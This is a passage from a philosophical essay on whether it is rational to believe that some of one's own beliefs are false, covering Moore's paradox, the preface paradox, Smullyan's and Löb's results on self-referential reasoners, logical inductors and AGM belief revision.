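So if her beliefs contain no explicit contradiction, the belief in line 1 is false. Rieger calls a claim Moorean if it is consistent but can't be true when a reasoner believes it, assuming the axioms K and D. He thinks this plausibly explains why such beliefs are irrational, since anyone who holds one must have a false belief.

Hintikka's logic included positive introspection (axiom 4 of KD45). Páez considers this too strong, because someone can believe that it is raining without having any belief about that belief. He replaces it with *Bp* → ¬*B*¬*Bp*, meaning that a reasoner who believes *p* doesn't also believe that it lacks this belief. Rieger reaches the same principle in its contrapositive form, *B*¬*Bp* → ¬*Bp*, and proves that it is exactly strong enough to rule out every Moorean belief.

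This principle requires much less self-knowledge than KD45. The gardener satisfies it, because whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and she never believes both a claim and its negation. She therefore has no Moorean beliefs, yet she believes that she has a false belief about the snails. So a reasoner can be modest without having any Moorean beliefs.

### Whether modesty is a disguised case

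One can still make modesty look Moorean by writing out what it says. If *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are all of Ruth's other beliefs, she believes

(*Bp*₁ ∧ ¬*p*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*Bp*ₙ ∧ ¬*p*ₙ).

Every part of this is a Moorean claim for her. It would be absurd for her to believe that she is wrong about Tirana, or to believe that she is wrong about the farm. A critic may ask how it can then be sensible to believe that one of these things is true. If the list contained only one belief, the formula would be Moore's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a picture of the paradoxes as Russian dolls, with Moore's paradox inside the preface paradox.

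The reply is that a person can believe an "or" statement without believing any of its parts. For example, someone may know only that a coin is under one of two cups. Likewise, Ruth doesn't disown any particular belief. The proof about the farm needed only the principle that someone who believes "*p* and *q*" also believes each part. Williams accepts this principle but rejects its converse, that someone who believes each part always believes the whole. He compares a person with very many beliefs to a child who has left her mother's shopping list at home and recognises each item when she sees it, but can't remember the list. Deriving an explicit contradiction from modesty requires the converse or another principle that allows the same step.

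Expressions of modesty are also unremarkable regardless of person or tense. "Some of what I believe is false" is as ordinary as "Some of what she believes is false" or "Some of what I believed at fifty was false".

The two kinds of belief also differ in their evidence. De Almeida (2001) argues in *What Moore's Paradox Is About* that any evidence a believer could have for a Moorean claim is overridden. For example, a deed showing that the cousin never sold the farm would be a reason for Ruth to stop believing that he did, and "I believe that he sold it" would then no longer be true of her. Her record of past mistakes, by contrast, supports the modesty statement without changing her beliefs about the farm and Tirana.

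Rieger's explanation of what is wrong with Moorean beliefs creates a difficulty here, because a modest person is also certain to have a false belief. In a note, Rieger grants that the preface and lottery paradoxes cast doubt on the principle that nobody should hold a set of beliefs that is guaranteed to include a falsehood. But his explanation needs only a weaker principle, that nobody should hold a belief that can't be true while she holds it. Moorean beliefs violate this principle. The modesty belief doesn't, and the version that also applies to itself can't be *false* while she holds it. Ruth would have one fewer false belief if she gave up a Moorean belief, but she would still be wrong about the farm if she gave up her modesty.

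Moore's paradox may involve more than guaranteed falsehood. Rieger mentions Roy Sorensen's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining". This can be true even if the speaker believes it, yet it still sounds irrational. A critic could say that modesty is irrational in a similar way. But some Moorean remarks seem excusable. Fileva describes a boy in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* who has worked out that a train will pass safely over him if he lies still on the track, but faints when it does. He could have said "The train can't hurt me, but I don't believe that", and Fileva sees nothing irrational in his state of mind. So a resemblance to Moore's sentences doesn't settle whether a belief is rational, and an opponent of modesty has to explain what is wrong with it.

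### Evnine's argument

In his 2001 paper *Learning from One's Mistakes*, Simon Evnine grants that other people's beliefs and our own former ones provide impressive inductive evidence of error. He nevertheless denies that it is ideally rational to believe that some of one's *current* beliefs are false. He argues that a person's current beliefs represent a commitment, and that taking some of them to be false would undermine it. He uses Moore's paradox to explain what sort of commitment this is.

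This argument succeeds only if believing *p* commits a person to the truth of *p*, a claim that Moore's paradox supports. It also requires that separate commitments add up to a commitment to all of them being fulfilled, and that it is irrational to expect to fall short of that.

Promises give some reason to doubt the last of these. Suppose a doctor sincerely promises each of 40 patients that she will phone by Friday. She knows she has forgotten somebody every previous week, and concludes that she probably will again, or even that she will. Her promises all still stand, but she has a reason to keep a list by the phone, and perhaps to tell her patients to ring if they haven't heard from her, which is much like what an author does in a preface. She would undermine her promise to a particular patient only if she made it while believing that she wouldn't phone that patient.

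The claim that commitments add up is harder to assess. Evnine can support it with his defence of believing conjunctions, a subject he wrote about in 1999 and returned to in his 2008 book *Epistemic Dimensions of Personhood*. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that believing a conjunction *is* believing its conjuncts, unless a person has partitioned her mind to protect herself from an inconsistency. If this is right, then Ruth already believes the conjunction of all her beliefs, even if she could never think it through, and her modesty contradicts it.

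The review gives a good counterexample to the claim that people automatically believe the conjunction of their beliefs. Nick believes that there is a spare coat on the rack in the hall and that Nora needs a coat, but he doesn't offer her one. The obvious explanation is that he hasn't put the two beliefs together. If he automatically believed the conjunction, we would have to suppose that he didn't want to help or that he was hiding something from himself. Ordinary limits of attention and memory also keep beliefs separate, without any bad motive or self-deception.

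Evnine also argues for the conjunction principle on the grounds that, in a preface case, the author's beliefs are still inconsistent without the conjunctive belief that the principle produces. He infers that something else must have caused the trouble. The review replies that the principle may still make a bad situation worse, and that it isn't clear the author was in a bad situation before she applied it. This reply seems right, because the principle turns merely inconsistent beliefs into an explicit contradiction.

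A different part of the book suggests a more limited conclusion. Evnine argues that a person can't take herself to be too fallible and still count as a believer. If, for a wide range of claims, she treated her own belief that *p* as sufficient evidence against *p*, the difference between believing *p* and believing its negation would blur. The reviewer could not follow this step, but an example may help. Suppose a contestant answers 196 yes-or-no questions and expects 150 of her answers to be wrong. She could reverse them all and expect only 46 errors, so it would be hard to say why she believed her original answers rather than the reversed ones. A contestant who expects only one error gains nothing by reversing an answer, since it is almost certainly right. On this reading, Evnine's limit rules out believing that most of one's answers are wrong, which goes far beyond Ruth's modesty.

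Some of the book even seems to favour modesty. Evnine argues that people's beliefs get better over time, and that being a person requires some knowledge of this. He concludes that we should generally treat our future selves as experts. Beliefs could improve just by becoming more numerous, but Ruth's improved partly because she found out that the hay fever tablets weren't painkillers. If she expects more improvement of this kind, she expects that some of her present beliefs need correcting.

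Evnine also thinks that a person can't be fully impartial about her own beliefs, because they make up her point of view. An impartial judge would treat Ruth's beliefs like those of any other woman of sixty and expect some to be false. On Evnine's account, Ruth can't fully adopt this attitude without ceasing to have a point of view. But he describes this as a conflict between being a person and being impartially rational. If he is right, the conflict shows at most that modesty is hard for a person to live with, not that her evidence fails to support it.

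### Believing something that might be false

A more cautious author could say only that each claim might be false, as MacIver's speaker says of his train. In *Believing epistemic contradictions*, Beddor and Goldstein (2018) find a puzzle even in this weaker remark. Ari, a burglar, has watched a house for hours and believes that it is empty. She knows that careful watching can fail, so she also believes that it might not be empty. Both beliefs seem coherent, but the sentence "Ari believes that the house is empty and might not be empty" makes her sound confused.

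Beddor and Goldstein conclude that a person can coherently believe *p* and believe that *p* might be false, but can't coherently believe "*p*, and *p* might be false". To support the first claim, they cite remarks such as "I believe the movie starts at 7, but it might start later". They also argue that belief doesn't require certainty, and that a coherent person who isn't certain of something is in a position to believe that it might be false. An objector could say that certainty is very demanding. If being certain that the Lions will lose required being willing to stake one's life on it to win a penny, hardly anyone would be certain of anything, and hardly anyone could believe there was *no* chance of the Lions winning. Beddor and Goldstein reply that the standards for "certain" vary with the context, so in an ordinary conversation we can say that Jim is certain the Lions will lose.

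Reading "might be false" as "I don't know that it is true" doesn't explain the oddness either. Thelma believes that God exists and also believes that she doesn't know it, because she regards it as a matter of faith. Her state of mind is intelligible, but "Thelma believes that God exists and might not exist" sounds as bad as the remark about Ari. Reading "might" as "for all I believe" does explain the oddness, by turning the remark into Moore's paradox, but it also makes Ari incoherent for having the two separate beliefs.

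Their own account combines credences with a theory of meaning on which a sentence is an instruction for updating one's information. A person believes a sentence if her credence in what remains after the update is high enough. An ordinary sentence removes the possibilities in which it is false. A "might" sentence is a test that removes nothing if at least one remaining possibility fits it and removes everything otherwise. An "and" sentence applies its parts in order. Suppose Ari's credence that the house is empty is 0.98 and her threshold for belief is 0.95.

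| Sentence | Possibilities left after the update | Ari's credence in them | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house is empty | Those in which it is empty | 0.98 | Yes |
| The house might not be empty | All of them | 1 | Yes |
| The house is empty and might not be empty | None | 0 | No |

In the last row, the first half of the sentence removes every possibility in which someone is at home, so the second half fails its test. Ari believes each half but not the whole. Beddor and Goldstein point out that this happens with virtually every less-than-certain belief, so there is "no need to look to lotteries and prefaces" for failures of closure.

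This failure is quite different from the one in the preface paradox, so it can't easily be used against the conjunction principle there. When Edith joins her historical claims, her credence falls only a little at each step, and her doubt about the result is never more than the sum of her doubts about its parts. Ari's doubts about the two halves are 0.02 and 0, yet her doubt about the whole is 1. A "might" sentence doesn't behave like an ordinary claim that is true in some possibilities and false in others. Evnine could therefore accept everything in the table and restrict his conjunction principle to claims without "might".

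The account is still useful for describing a cautious author. If Edith writes a book of five claims, she can believe that all five are true (0.951) and also that there might be a mistake among them, and her beliefs about the town will still be consistent. With 299 claims, she believes outright that there *is* a mistake. That belief contains no "might", so this treatment of Ari doesn't help reconcile it with her other beliefs.

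### Belief and acceptance

Perhaps the author was never committed to the truth of her claims. Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for a broad attitude of treating a claim as true for some purpose and temporarily ignoring the possibility that it is false. Belief is one way of accepting something, but people also accept things they don't believe. A detective may accept that the butler is telling the truth to see what follows. A historian may accept everything in her book for the purposes of her inquiry, while believing only that most of it is right. Her preface would then be consistent with everything she *believes*.

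*Logic of the Preface Paradox* (2008) considers a related way of weakening the author's position, on which she has made every effort to avoid errors but only hopes that the book contains none. It rejects this because a careful author who has repeatedly checked her manuscript may believe that it contains no errors, and may be entitled to. This applies more strongly to single claims. An author who has read the council's minutes for 1871 believes that the bridge opened that year, rather than merely hoping that it did.

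Moore's paradox provides a test of whether she merely accepts the claim. If she accepted it without believing it, she could truthfully write "The bridge opened in 1871, but I don't believe that it did", which would be absurd in a history book. But the detective can say "Let's take it that the butler is telling the truth, though I don't believe he is", and Páez's examples showed that the absurdity disappears in suppositions. A book that reports its author's findings is much closer to assertion than to supposition. Readers who planned an anniversary for the bridge would feel misled if they learned that she had adopted the date only to get her chapter written.

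Some parts of a book may fit Stalnaker's description well. Suppose two sources disagree about the order of events in a strike, and the historian picks the slightly more likely order so that she can tell a continuous story. She accepts that order without quite believing it, and if she expected mistakes only in passages like this, her beliefs would be consistent. But she also has reason to expect mistakes among the claims she does believe, because her earlier books had errors among such claims too.

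Littlejohn suggests that people who disagree about consistency may mean different attitudes by "belief". This could explain part of the disagreement about authors, but it helps less with total modesty, because Ruth isn't writing a book or pursuing an inquiry for which she has adopted her opinions. She moves her car when it rains heavily because she believes her street floods. If she merely accepted such things, it would be hard to find anything she believed.

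## Why a reasoner cannot safely believe in its own accuracy

Even item-by-item commitment to one's own beliefs is dangerous for reasoners who can form sentences about whether they believe those very sentences, although only wholesale commitment has looked immodest so far. Smullyan (1986) studied such reasoners in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* by comparing what a logician believes with what a mathematical theory proves. *Forever Undecided* presents the results as a series of puzzles.

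### "You will never believe this"

Many of the puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let *k* be the claim that this native is a knight. He is a knight exactly when his statement is true, so a reasoner who believes the rules of the island will believe

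*k* ↔ ¬*Bk*,

where *Bk* now means that the reasoner believes *k* at some time or other. The island is only a device for producing such a claim. The sentence "You will never believe this sentence" would do just as well.

Smullyan's simplest reasoner, type 1, believes every tautology, and believes *q* whenever it believes both *p* and *p* → *q*. A conceited reasoner also believes *Bp* → *p* for every claim *p*. If a conceited reasoner of type 1 believes *k* ↔ ¬*Bk*, it will have a false belief.

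1. It believes *Bk* → ¬*k*, which follows from the equivalence.
2. It believes *Bk* → *k*, because it is conceited.
3. It therefore believes ¬*Bk*, since *Bk* would imply both *k* and ¬*k*.
4. By the equivalence, it then believes *k*.
5. So *Bk* is true, and its belief in ¬*Bk* is false.

The proof works even if the reasoner is wrong about the rules of the island. If the rules do hold, *k* is also false, so the reasoner is mistaken about the claim on which it trusted its own accuracy.

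The reasoner believes *k* and also believes that it doesn't believe *k*, a condition Smullyan calls "peculiar". These beliefs are not yet contradictory, but anyone who holds them could sincerely say "He is a knight, but I don't believe it", which is the omissive form of Moore's paradox. The reasoner reached this absurdity just by trusting its own accuracy, without any logical mistake.

A reasoner can still *be* accurate if it doesn't believe that it is. Suppose that the rules of the island hold and all of the reasoner's beliefs are true. If it believed *k*, *k* would be false. So it never believes *k*, and *k* is therefore true. We can follow this argument, but the reasoner can't use it without believing that all its own beliefs are true. It can't believe ¬*k* either, since that is false, so it stays undecided about the native.

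### More self-knowledge makes matters worse

Smullyan's other types of reasoner know more about themselves. A type 1\* reasoner that believes *p* → *q* also believes *Bp* → *Bq*. A type 2 reasoner believes that its beliefs obey modus ponens. A type 3 reasoner is also "normal", meaning that whenever it believes *p*, it believes that it believes *p*. A type 4 reasoner knows that it is normal, so it believes *Bp* → *BBp* for every *p*. There is no need for a type 5, because a type 4 reasoner already knows that it is of type 4. Each type 4 reasoner can prove about itself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by elementary logic.

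The table shows what happens to reasoners that believe *k* ↔ ¬*Bk* and also trust themselves in some way.

| Type | What it believes about itself | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For each claim, if it believes the claim, the claim is true | It becomes peculiar |
| 1\* | It will never be peculiar | It becomes peculiar |
| 3 | It will never be peculiar | It becomes inconsistent |
| 4 | It will never be inconsistent | It becomes inconsistent |

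Smullyan finds the second row "a bit sad", because it is hardly conceited to think that one isn't peculiar. In the last row, the reasoner argues that if it ever believed *k*, it would believe the native's statement that it doesn't believe *k*. Being normal, it would also believe that it *does* believe *k*, which would be a contradiction. Since it trusts that it will never contradict itself, it concludes that it will never believe *k*. But that is what the native said, so the reasoner infers that he is a knight. It now believes *k*, notices that it does, and concludes that the native's statement was false.

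If we read *Bp* as "the theory proves *p*", the last row becomes Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a sufficiently strong, consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. A visitor to the island could avoid the problem by doubting the rules, but this isn't possible for arithmetic, because Gödel found a sentence *g* for which arithmetic proves *g* ↔ ¬*Bg*.

Smullyan warns against reading the theorem as a reason to doubt arithmetic. An inconsistent theory of this kind proves everything, including its own consistency. So a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no more reassuring than a stranger's claim that he always tells the truth.

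### Löb's theorem

Smullyan tells another story about a type 4 reasoner with rheumatism, who visits the island for its mineral baths. A doctor the reasoner trusts has said that the cure will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner has no evidence that it will ever believe this, and starts to worry. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." This is enough to make the reasoner believe that the cure will work, although the native may be a knave and has given no evidence about the baths.

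This is an instance of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. For a reasoner, it states that under certain conditions, anyone who believes *Bp* → *p* also believes *p*. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions:

- There is a sentence *k* equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then *p*", or in symbols *k* ↔ (*Bk* → *p*), and the reasoner believes the equivalence.
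- The reasoner's beliefs satisfy axiom K, so they are closed under modus ponens.
- They satisfy axiom 4, so whatever it believes, it believes that it believes.
- It believes every theorem of its own logic, including the two axioms just mentioned.

Suppose that a reasoner meets these conditions and believes *Bp* → *p*. It will then believe each of the following in turn.

1. *k* → (*Bk* → *p*). This is half of the equivalence.
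2. *Bk* → *B*(*Bk* → *p*), because it knows that if it believes *k*, it will also believe what follows from *k*.
3. *Bk* → (*BBk* → *Bp*), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. *Bk* → *BBk*, which is axiom 4.
5. *Bk* → *Bp*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. *Bp* → *p*, by assumption.
7. *Bk* → *p*, from lines 5 and 6.
8. *k*, because line 7 is what *k* is equivalent to.
9. *Bk*, because it has just come to believe *k* and is aware of this.
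10. *p*, from lines 7 and 9.

In the story, *p* is the claim that the cure will work, the doctor supplies line 6, and the native supplies *k*. The only evidence for *p* in the derivation is the reasoner's belief that it would be right if it believed *p*.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable". Such a sentence is true and provable, although it seems that it could equally well be false and unprovable. If *h* is equivalent to *Bh*, then *Bh* → *h* is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is *h*.

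The theorem also creates a problem for Willard-Kyle's friendly demon, who makes a coin land whichever way you believe it will. A reasoner that meets Löb's conditions and trusts the demon believes "if I believe the coin will land heads, it will", and the same about tails. It must therefore believe both that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails, so the demon can't keep his promise.

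### From trust in each belief to belief in everything

Believing *Bp* → *p* is harmless for a reasoner that already believes *p*. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent reasoner meeting the four conditions can believe *Bp* → *p* only if it already believes *p*, which is what Smullyan means by calling a reasoner modest.

Item-by-item commitment requires more, because it covers every claim, whether or not the reasoner believes it. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner with this commitment must believe every claim, including that Tirana is the capital of Albania and that it isn't. This follows even if the reasoner never combines its beliefs into the general claim that all of them are true, so the earlier defence, that item-by-item commitment falls short of that general claim, doesn't help here.

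A single instance is enough to cause the collapse. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since ⊥ is false, *B*⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬*B*⊥, or "I don't believe a contradiction". A modest reasoner that believes this must believe ⊥. So Löb's theorem leads back to Gödel's result, and a reasoner can become inconsistent just by being sure that it is consistent.

The gardener who always overestimates her snails shows that believing some of one's own beliefs are false does not protect a reasoner from inconsistency. She believes that one of her beliefs is false, but she also believes that her beliefs are consistent, because they are consistent in every situation she considers possible. Her position is coherent only because her model contains no claim that is equivalent to her not believing that same claim. If she could form such a claim, her confidence in her own consistency would make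 her inconsistent, even if she still believed that one of her beliefs was false.

Smullyan also shows that a modest reasoner that is consistent and at least of type 1\* can't believe, of any claim, that it doesn't believe that claim. A contradiction implies everything, so a logically perfect reasoner with contradictory beliefs would believe every claim. Admitting that it lacked even one belief would therefore amount to saying that it was consistent, which it can't safely believe.

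Ruth has no opinion about the weather in Lima and can safely say so. Her beliefs aren't closed under logic, so she could contradict herself about one thing without believing everything. The result is a problem for idealised thinkers, and it strengthens Goodman's case against requiring them to know what they don't believe, because even one piece of such knowledge would lead this kind of reasoner to believe everything.

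### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

A reasoner can believe that it is inconsistent without contradiction, even though believing in its own consistency is dangerous. Arithmetic provides an example.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so PA can express the statement Con(PA), that no number encodes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. By Gödel's theorem, if PA is consistent, it can't prove Con(PA). Let *T* be PA plus the negation of Con(PA) as a new axiom. If PA is consistent, *T* is too, because if *T* led to a contradiction, PA could prove Con(PA) by *reductio*. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2016), an equivalent way to state Gödel's theorem is that a consistent theory of the right kind stays consistent when we add the false claim that it is inconsistent.

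*T* proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent. Raatikainen, in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, gives *T* as an example of a consistent theory with a false theorem. Yan Sheng adds that every proof in PA is also a proof in *T*, and that *T* can prove this. Since *T* proves that PA contains a proof of 0 = 1, it also proves that *T* contains one. *T* is therefore consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

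The theorems of *T* resemble the beliefs of an author with an infinitely long book. For each number, *T* proves by routine checking that this number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves that *some* number does. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent (ω stands for the collection of whole numbers). *Forever Undecided* repeats Paul Halmos's joke about an ω-inconsistent mother, who tells her child that there is something he may do, but says no to each thing he suggests. The infinite lottery had the same structure, since each ticket was expected to lose but one was expected to win. In the lottery, though, one of the individual claims was false, as is usually the case in a book, whereas in *T* the individual claims are all true and the admission of error is false.

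*T* is therefore a poor model of Ruth's modesty. It proves "*T* proves 0 = 1, and 0 = 1 is false", which identifies the supposed mistake. A person who said this about her own beliefs would be stating the commissive form of Moore's paradox. Hintikka showed that such a belief can be true only if the believer has contradictory beliefs. *T* avoids the contradiction because its statement about itself is false. Ruth's modesty statement, by contrast, identifies no particular belief as mistaken and is supported by her record.

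Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if it believes *p* whenever it believes that it believes *p*. *T* is unstable, because it proves that it proves 0 = 1 but doesn't prove 0 = 1. A modest type 4 reasoner that is consistent and stable can believe neither that it is consistent nor that it is inconsistent. This resembles Olin's advice to withhold judgement about whether all one's beliefs are true, but the reason is different, because Smullyan's reasoner would become inconsistent or unstable if it believed either claim about its consistency.

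### Logics for reflective reasoners

None of this arises for the KD45 reasoner in ordinary possible-worlds models, because they contain no sentence equivalent to the reasoner's not believing it. Ahrenbach asks what happens if we add such sentences. KD45 already satisfies the other three of Löb's conditions, so Löb's theorem becomes derivable. Axiom D implies ¬*B*⊥, and therefore *B*⊥ → ⊥. Since this is a theorem, the reasoner believes it, and by Löb's theorem it also believes ⊥. But D implies that it doesn't, so the logic is inconsistent. The usual logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, become inconsistent in the same way, because they have "if the agent knows *p*, then *p* is true" as an axiom.

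This result had a precedent. Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason had found contradictions in theories that treated belief as a property of sentences, so many researchers in the 1980s preferred modal logics, which treat belief as an operator like *B*. In 1988, *Languages with Self Reference II* showed that modal logics are no safer from contradiction once they have the same power of self-reference.

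A defender of KD45 can say that it was never meant for self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about such sentences, that advanced artificial agents will be able to as well, and that logicians already use self-reference when they define common knowledge. The last point is weak. Something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge, and logicians have long added this definition to S5 without contradiction. The definition refers to itself only as something that people know, whereas Löb's sentence refers to itself in an "if" clause, which makes the derivation possible. The first point stands, though, because anyone can understand "you will never believe this sentence".

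Ahrenbach therefore proposes two weaker logics, which drop both introspection axioms for belief but keep K and D. Without axiom 4, the derivation of Löb's theorem stops at line 4. The reasoner can believe that it is consistent, but it may believe something without believing that it does. Each logic also includes a principle linking belief to knowledge. Writing *Kp* for "the agent knows *p*", we can state the two principles as

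*Bp* → ¬*B*¬*Kp* and *Bp* → ¬*K*¬*Kp*.

Under the first principle, an agent that believes *p* doesn't believe that it fails to know *p*. Under the second, weaker principle, it doesn't *know* that it fails to know *p*. Ahrenbach rejects Stalnaker's stronger principle that anyone who believes *p* believes that she knows it. Stalnaker's principle would bring back axiom 4 when combined with the principle that one believes whatever one knows, and a realistic agent should be too cautious to regard all its beliefs as knowledge.

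These logics prevent the collapse for belief, but knowledge is still a problem. Let *n* be the sentence "I don't know this sentence", so that *n* ↔ ¬*Kn*. If the agent knew *n*, then *n* would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know *n*, which means *n* is true. But we have just proved *n*, and in both logics the agent knows whatever is provable, so it knows *n*. This contradiction doesn't depend on introspection. Both logics are therefore safe only if we keep sentences like *n* out of them.

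A conceited reasoner, one that trusts itself on every claim, will still end up with a false belief without axiom 4 (introspection), because Smullyan's first proof used only type 1 reasoning.

One could instead keep Löb's theorem and give up axiom D, as logicians do when they study what is provable in arithmetic. Ahrenbach notes that Andrew Critch and others have used this approach to design programs that read each other's code, where each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. But these programs work with mathematical proof, and Ahrenbach wants a logic for agents that learn about the outside world from imperfect evidence.

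### Credences about one's own credences

Smullyan's reasoners either believe *k* or don't, but a reasoner with credences can believe it to a degree. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that assigns credences to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a slow but reliable process produces proofs. If it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, for example, it should give a credence of about 10 per cent to the claim that the digit is a 7.

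The definition treats credences as prices. If the reasoner's credence in a statement is 0.6, anyone can pay or receive 60 cents for a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. A trader who noticed a pattern in the reasoner's mistakes could profit from that pattern indefinitely, so a logical inductor has to learn such patterns, including patterns in its own credences.

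A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about itself. If its credence in a statement is between 0.6 and 0.7 today, and not too close to either limit, it becomes nearly certain that its credence is in that range. Garrabrant and colleagues test this with a probabilistic relative of Smullyan's sentence. Suppose a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how confident you are that "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80 per cent". If you become confident that the claim is true, your credence is too high for it to be true, and if you become confident that it is false, your credence is low enough to make it true. The best you can do is to have a credence so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below. A logical inductor learns to do this, and its credences in a series of such sentences converge on 0.8.

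We can use this to recover Smullyan's puzzle. Suppose that a logical inductor, like Edith, counts as believing a claim when its credence in the claim is at least 0.95. "I won't believe this sentence today" then means "my credence in this sentence today will be below 0.95", and the inductor's credence will settle very close to 0.95. It may be slightly above on some days, when the inductor believes the sentence and is wrong, and slightly below on others, when the sentence is true but the inductor doesn't believe it. No contradiction follows, because the inductor's knowledge of its own credences is unreliable very close to the threshold. Smullyan's type 4 reasoner had no such margin, since it was always aware of its own beliefs.

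A logical inductor can also trust its future opinions. Its present credence in a statement is close to the credence it expects to have later, so it doesn't expect to find that it was, on average, too confident or too doubtful. Roughly, if it learns that its later credence will be above 90 per cent, its present credence should rise to at least 90 per cent. This holds only if the information about its later credence is slightly imprecise. With exact information, it could judge the brain-scanner sentence better than its future self, since a later credence above 80 per cent would show that the sentence was false.

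This kind of trust is compatible with expecting mistakes, because small doubts about many statements add up. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a logical inductor's background theory can neither prove nor refute a statement, the inductor's credence in that statement never settles at 0 or 1. If the theory is PA, Con(PA) is such a statement, so the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent, as a conceited reasoner would, or that it is inconsistent, as *T* does. It does become nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up within any number of steps that a computable rule can specify in advance.

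These guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how long convergence takes are poor and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently. On any particular day, a logical inductor's estimates of its own credences could still be badly wrong.

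## Learning that some belief is false without learning which

Suppose Edith wrote the short book about the bridge, the mill and the mayor. An archivist she trusts completely tells her that at least one of its claims is false. He found the mistake years ago but no longer remembers where it was. Edith has to decide which of her beliefs to change, if any.

### The standard theory of belief revision

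Most logicians approach such cases through the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. They published it in 1985, twenty years after Makinson stated the preface paradox. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences closed under logic, meaning that the set contains everything that follows from it. A reasoner who revises this set by a new claim must accept the claim, keep the set closed, and remain consistent unless the claim is a contradiction.

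Edith therefore can't accept that there is an error and keep every claim, as Makinson's author does. An inconsistent closed set contains every sentence in the language, so she has to give something up. First she withdraws her belief that all three claims are true, along with anything else that would imply it. Then she adds the archivist's statement and its consequences.

She loses a claim at the first step, before she has accepted that there is an error. Because her beliefs are closed, she must give up at least one of the three claims if she stops believing that all three are true. She would therefore also lose a claim if she followed Olin's advice to withhold judgement about whether all her beliefs are true.

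Logic doesn't settle which claim to give up, so the theory relies on a ranking of beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how useful a belief is in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature normally ranks above a single fact. Let *c* be *s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ *s*₃. By the usual rules, *s*₁ survives the withdrawal of *c* exactly when *c* ranks below *c* ∨ *s*₁, which is equivalent to *s*₁. The rules also imply that a conjunction has the same rank as its lowest-ranked conjunct. So a claim survives only if it ranks above the lowest-ranked claim on the list.

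If the claim about the mayor ranks lowest, Edith gives up only that one, but her remaining beliefs then imply that the mayor was not a brewer. If all three claims rank equally, she gives up all three. She may still believe that at least two of them are true, provided she ranks that statement higher, but she has no opinion about the bridge in particular.

An extreme version of the theory, called full meet contraction, would make her give up even more. Her closed set contains odd consequences such as "all three claims are true, or Tirana is not the capital of Albania". She could keep that sentence and instead give up her belief that Tirana is the capital. Full meet contraction keeps only what survives on every such option, so she would believe only the archivist's statement and what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its properties highly unrealistic.

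Other versions let a reasoner reject new information that conflicts with beliefs it values more. Someone who agreed with Evnine could use them to reject modesty, but that would be a poor response to a reliable archivist.

Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, consider the different problem of modelling someone who gives up a belief without forming a new one. In their example, Alice believes that she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door might be open, and she then suspends judgement. They show that a popular kind of model, which ranks possibilities by plausibility and reorders them in response to new information, can't represent this change. In their own model, the possibilities that fit Alice's beliefs expand after Bob's remark to include some in which the door is open.

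The length of the list makes no difference in the AGM theory. If Edith had 299 equally entrenched claims and learned only that one of them was false, she would have to give up all of them.

### Collective defeat

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, object that the AGM theory considers only what a reasoner believes and what follows from it, not her reasons for believing it. They imagine being in a windowless room when Jones comes in and says that it is raining. Smith, whom they trust just as much, then says that it isn't. The two reports cancel out, and the sensible response is to believe neither.

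John Pollock called this "collective defeat" and extended it to larger sets. Suppose a person has equally good reasons for each of several claims, but the claims can't all be true given something else she is entitled to believe. She can then argue against each claim from the others. Pollock held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so each of these arguments is as strong as her reason for the claim it opposes. He concluded that she should believe none of the claims.

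In a fair lottery with a million tickets, this means that nobody should believe of any ticket that it will lose. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, supports the verdict by arguing that a $1 ticket with a one in a million chance of winning $1 billion is well worth buying, but that it would be irrational to buy it if one were justified in believing that it would lose. The same reasoning would rule out beliefs that Pollock wanted authors to keep. Edith is only 99 per cent sure that the bridge opened in 1871, so she ought to accept a $1 bet that pays $1 billion if it did not. By Pollock's argument, she would then not be justified in believing her own claim about the bridge.

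He did so by looking at why an author expects an error, which is that most books like hers contain at least one. A statistical reason like this loses its force when more specific information makes the conclusion less probable. Given that 298 of Edith's 299 claims are true, her book contains an error only if the last claim is false, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. In the lottery, by contrast, if all the other tickets have lost, the last one is certain to win. Pollock concluded that the author's beliefs about her subject defeat her reason for expecting an error, so she may believe that everything in her book is true.

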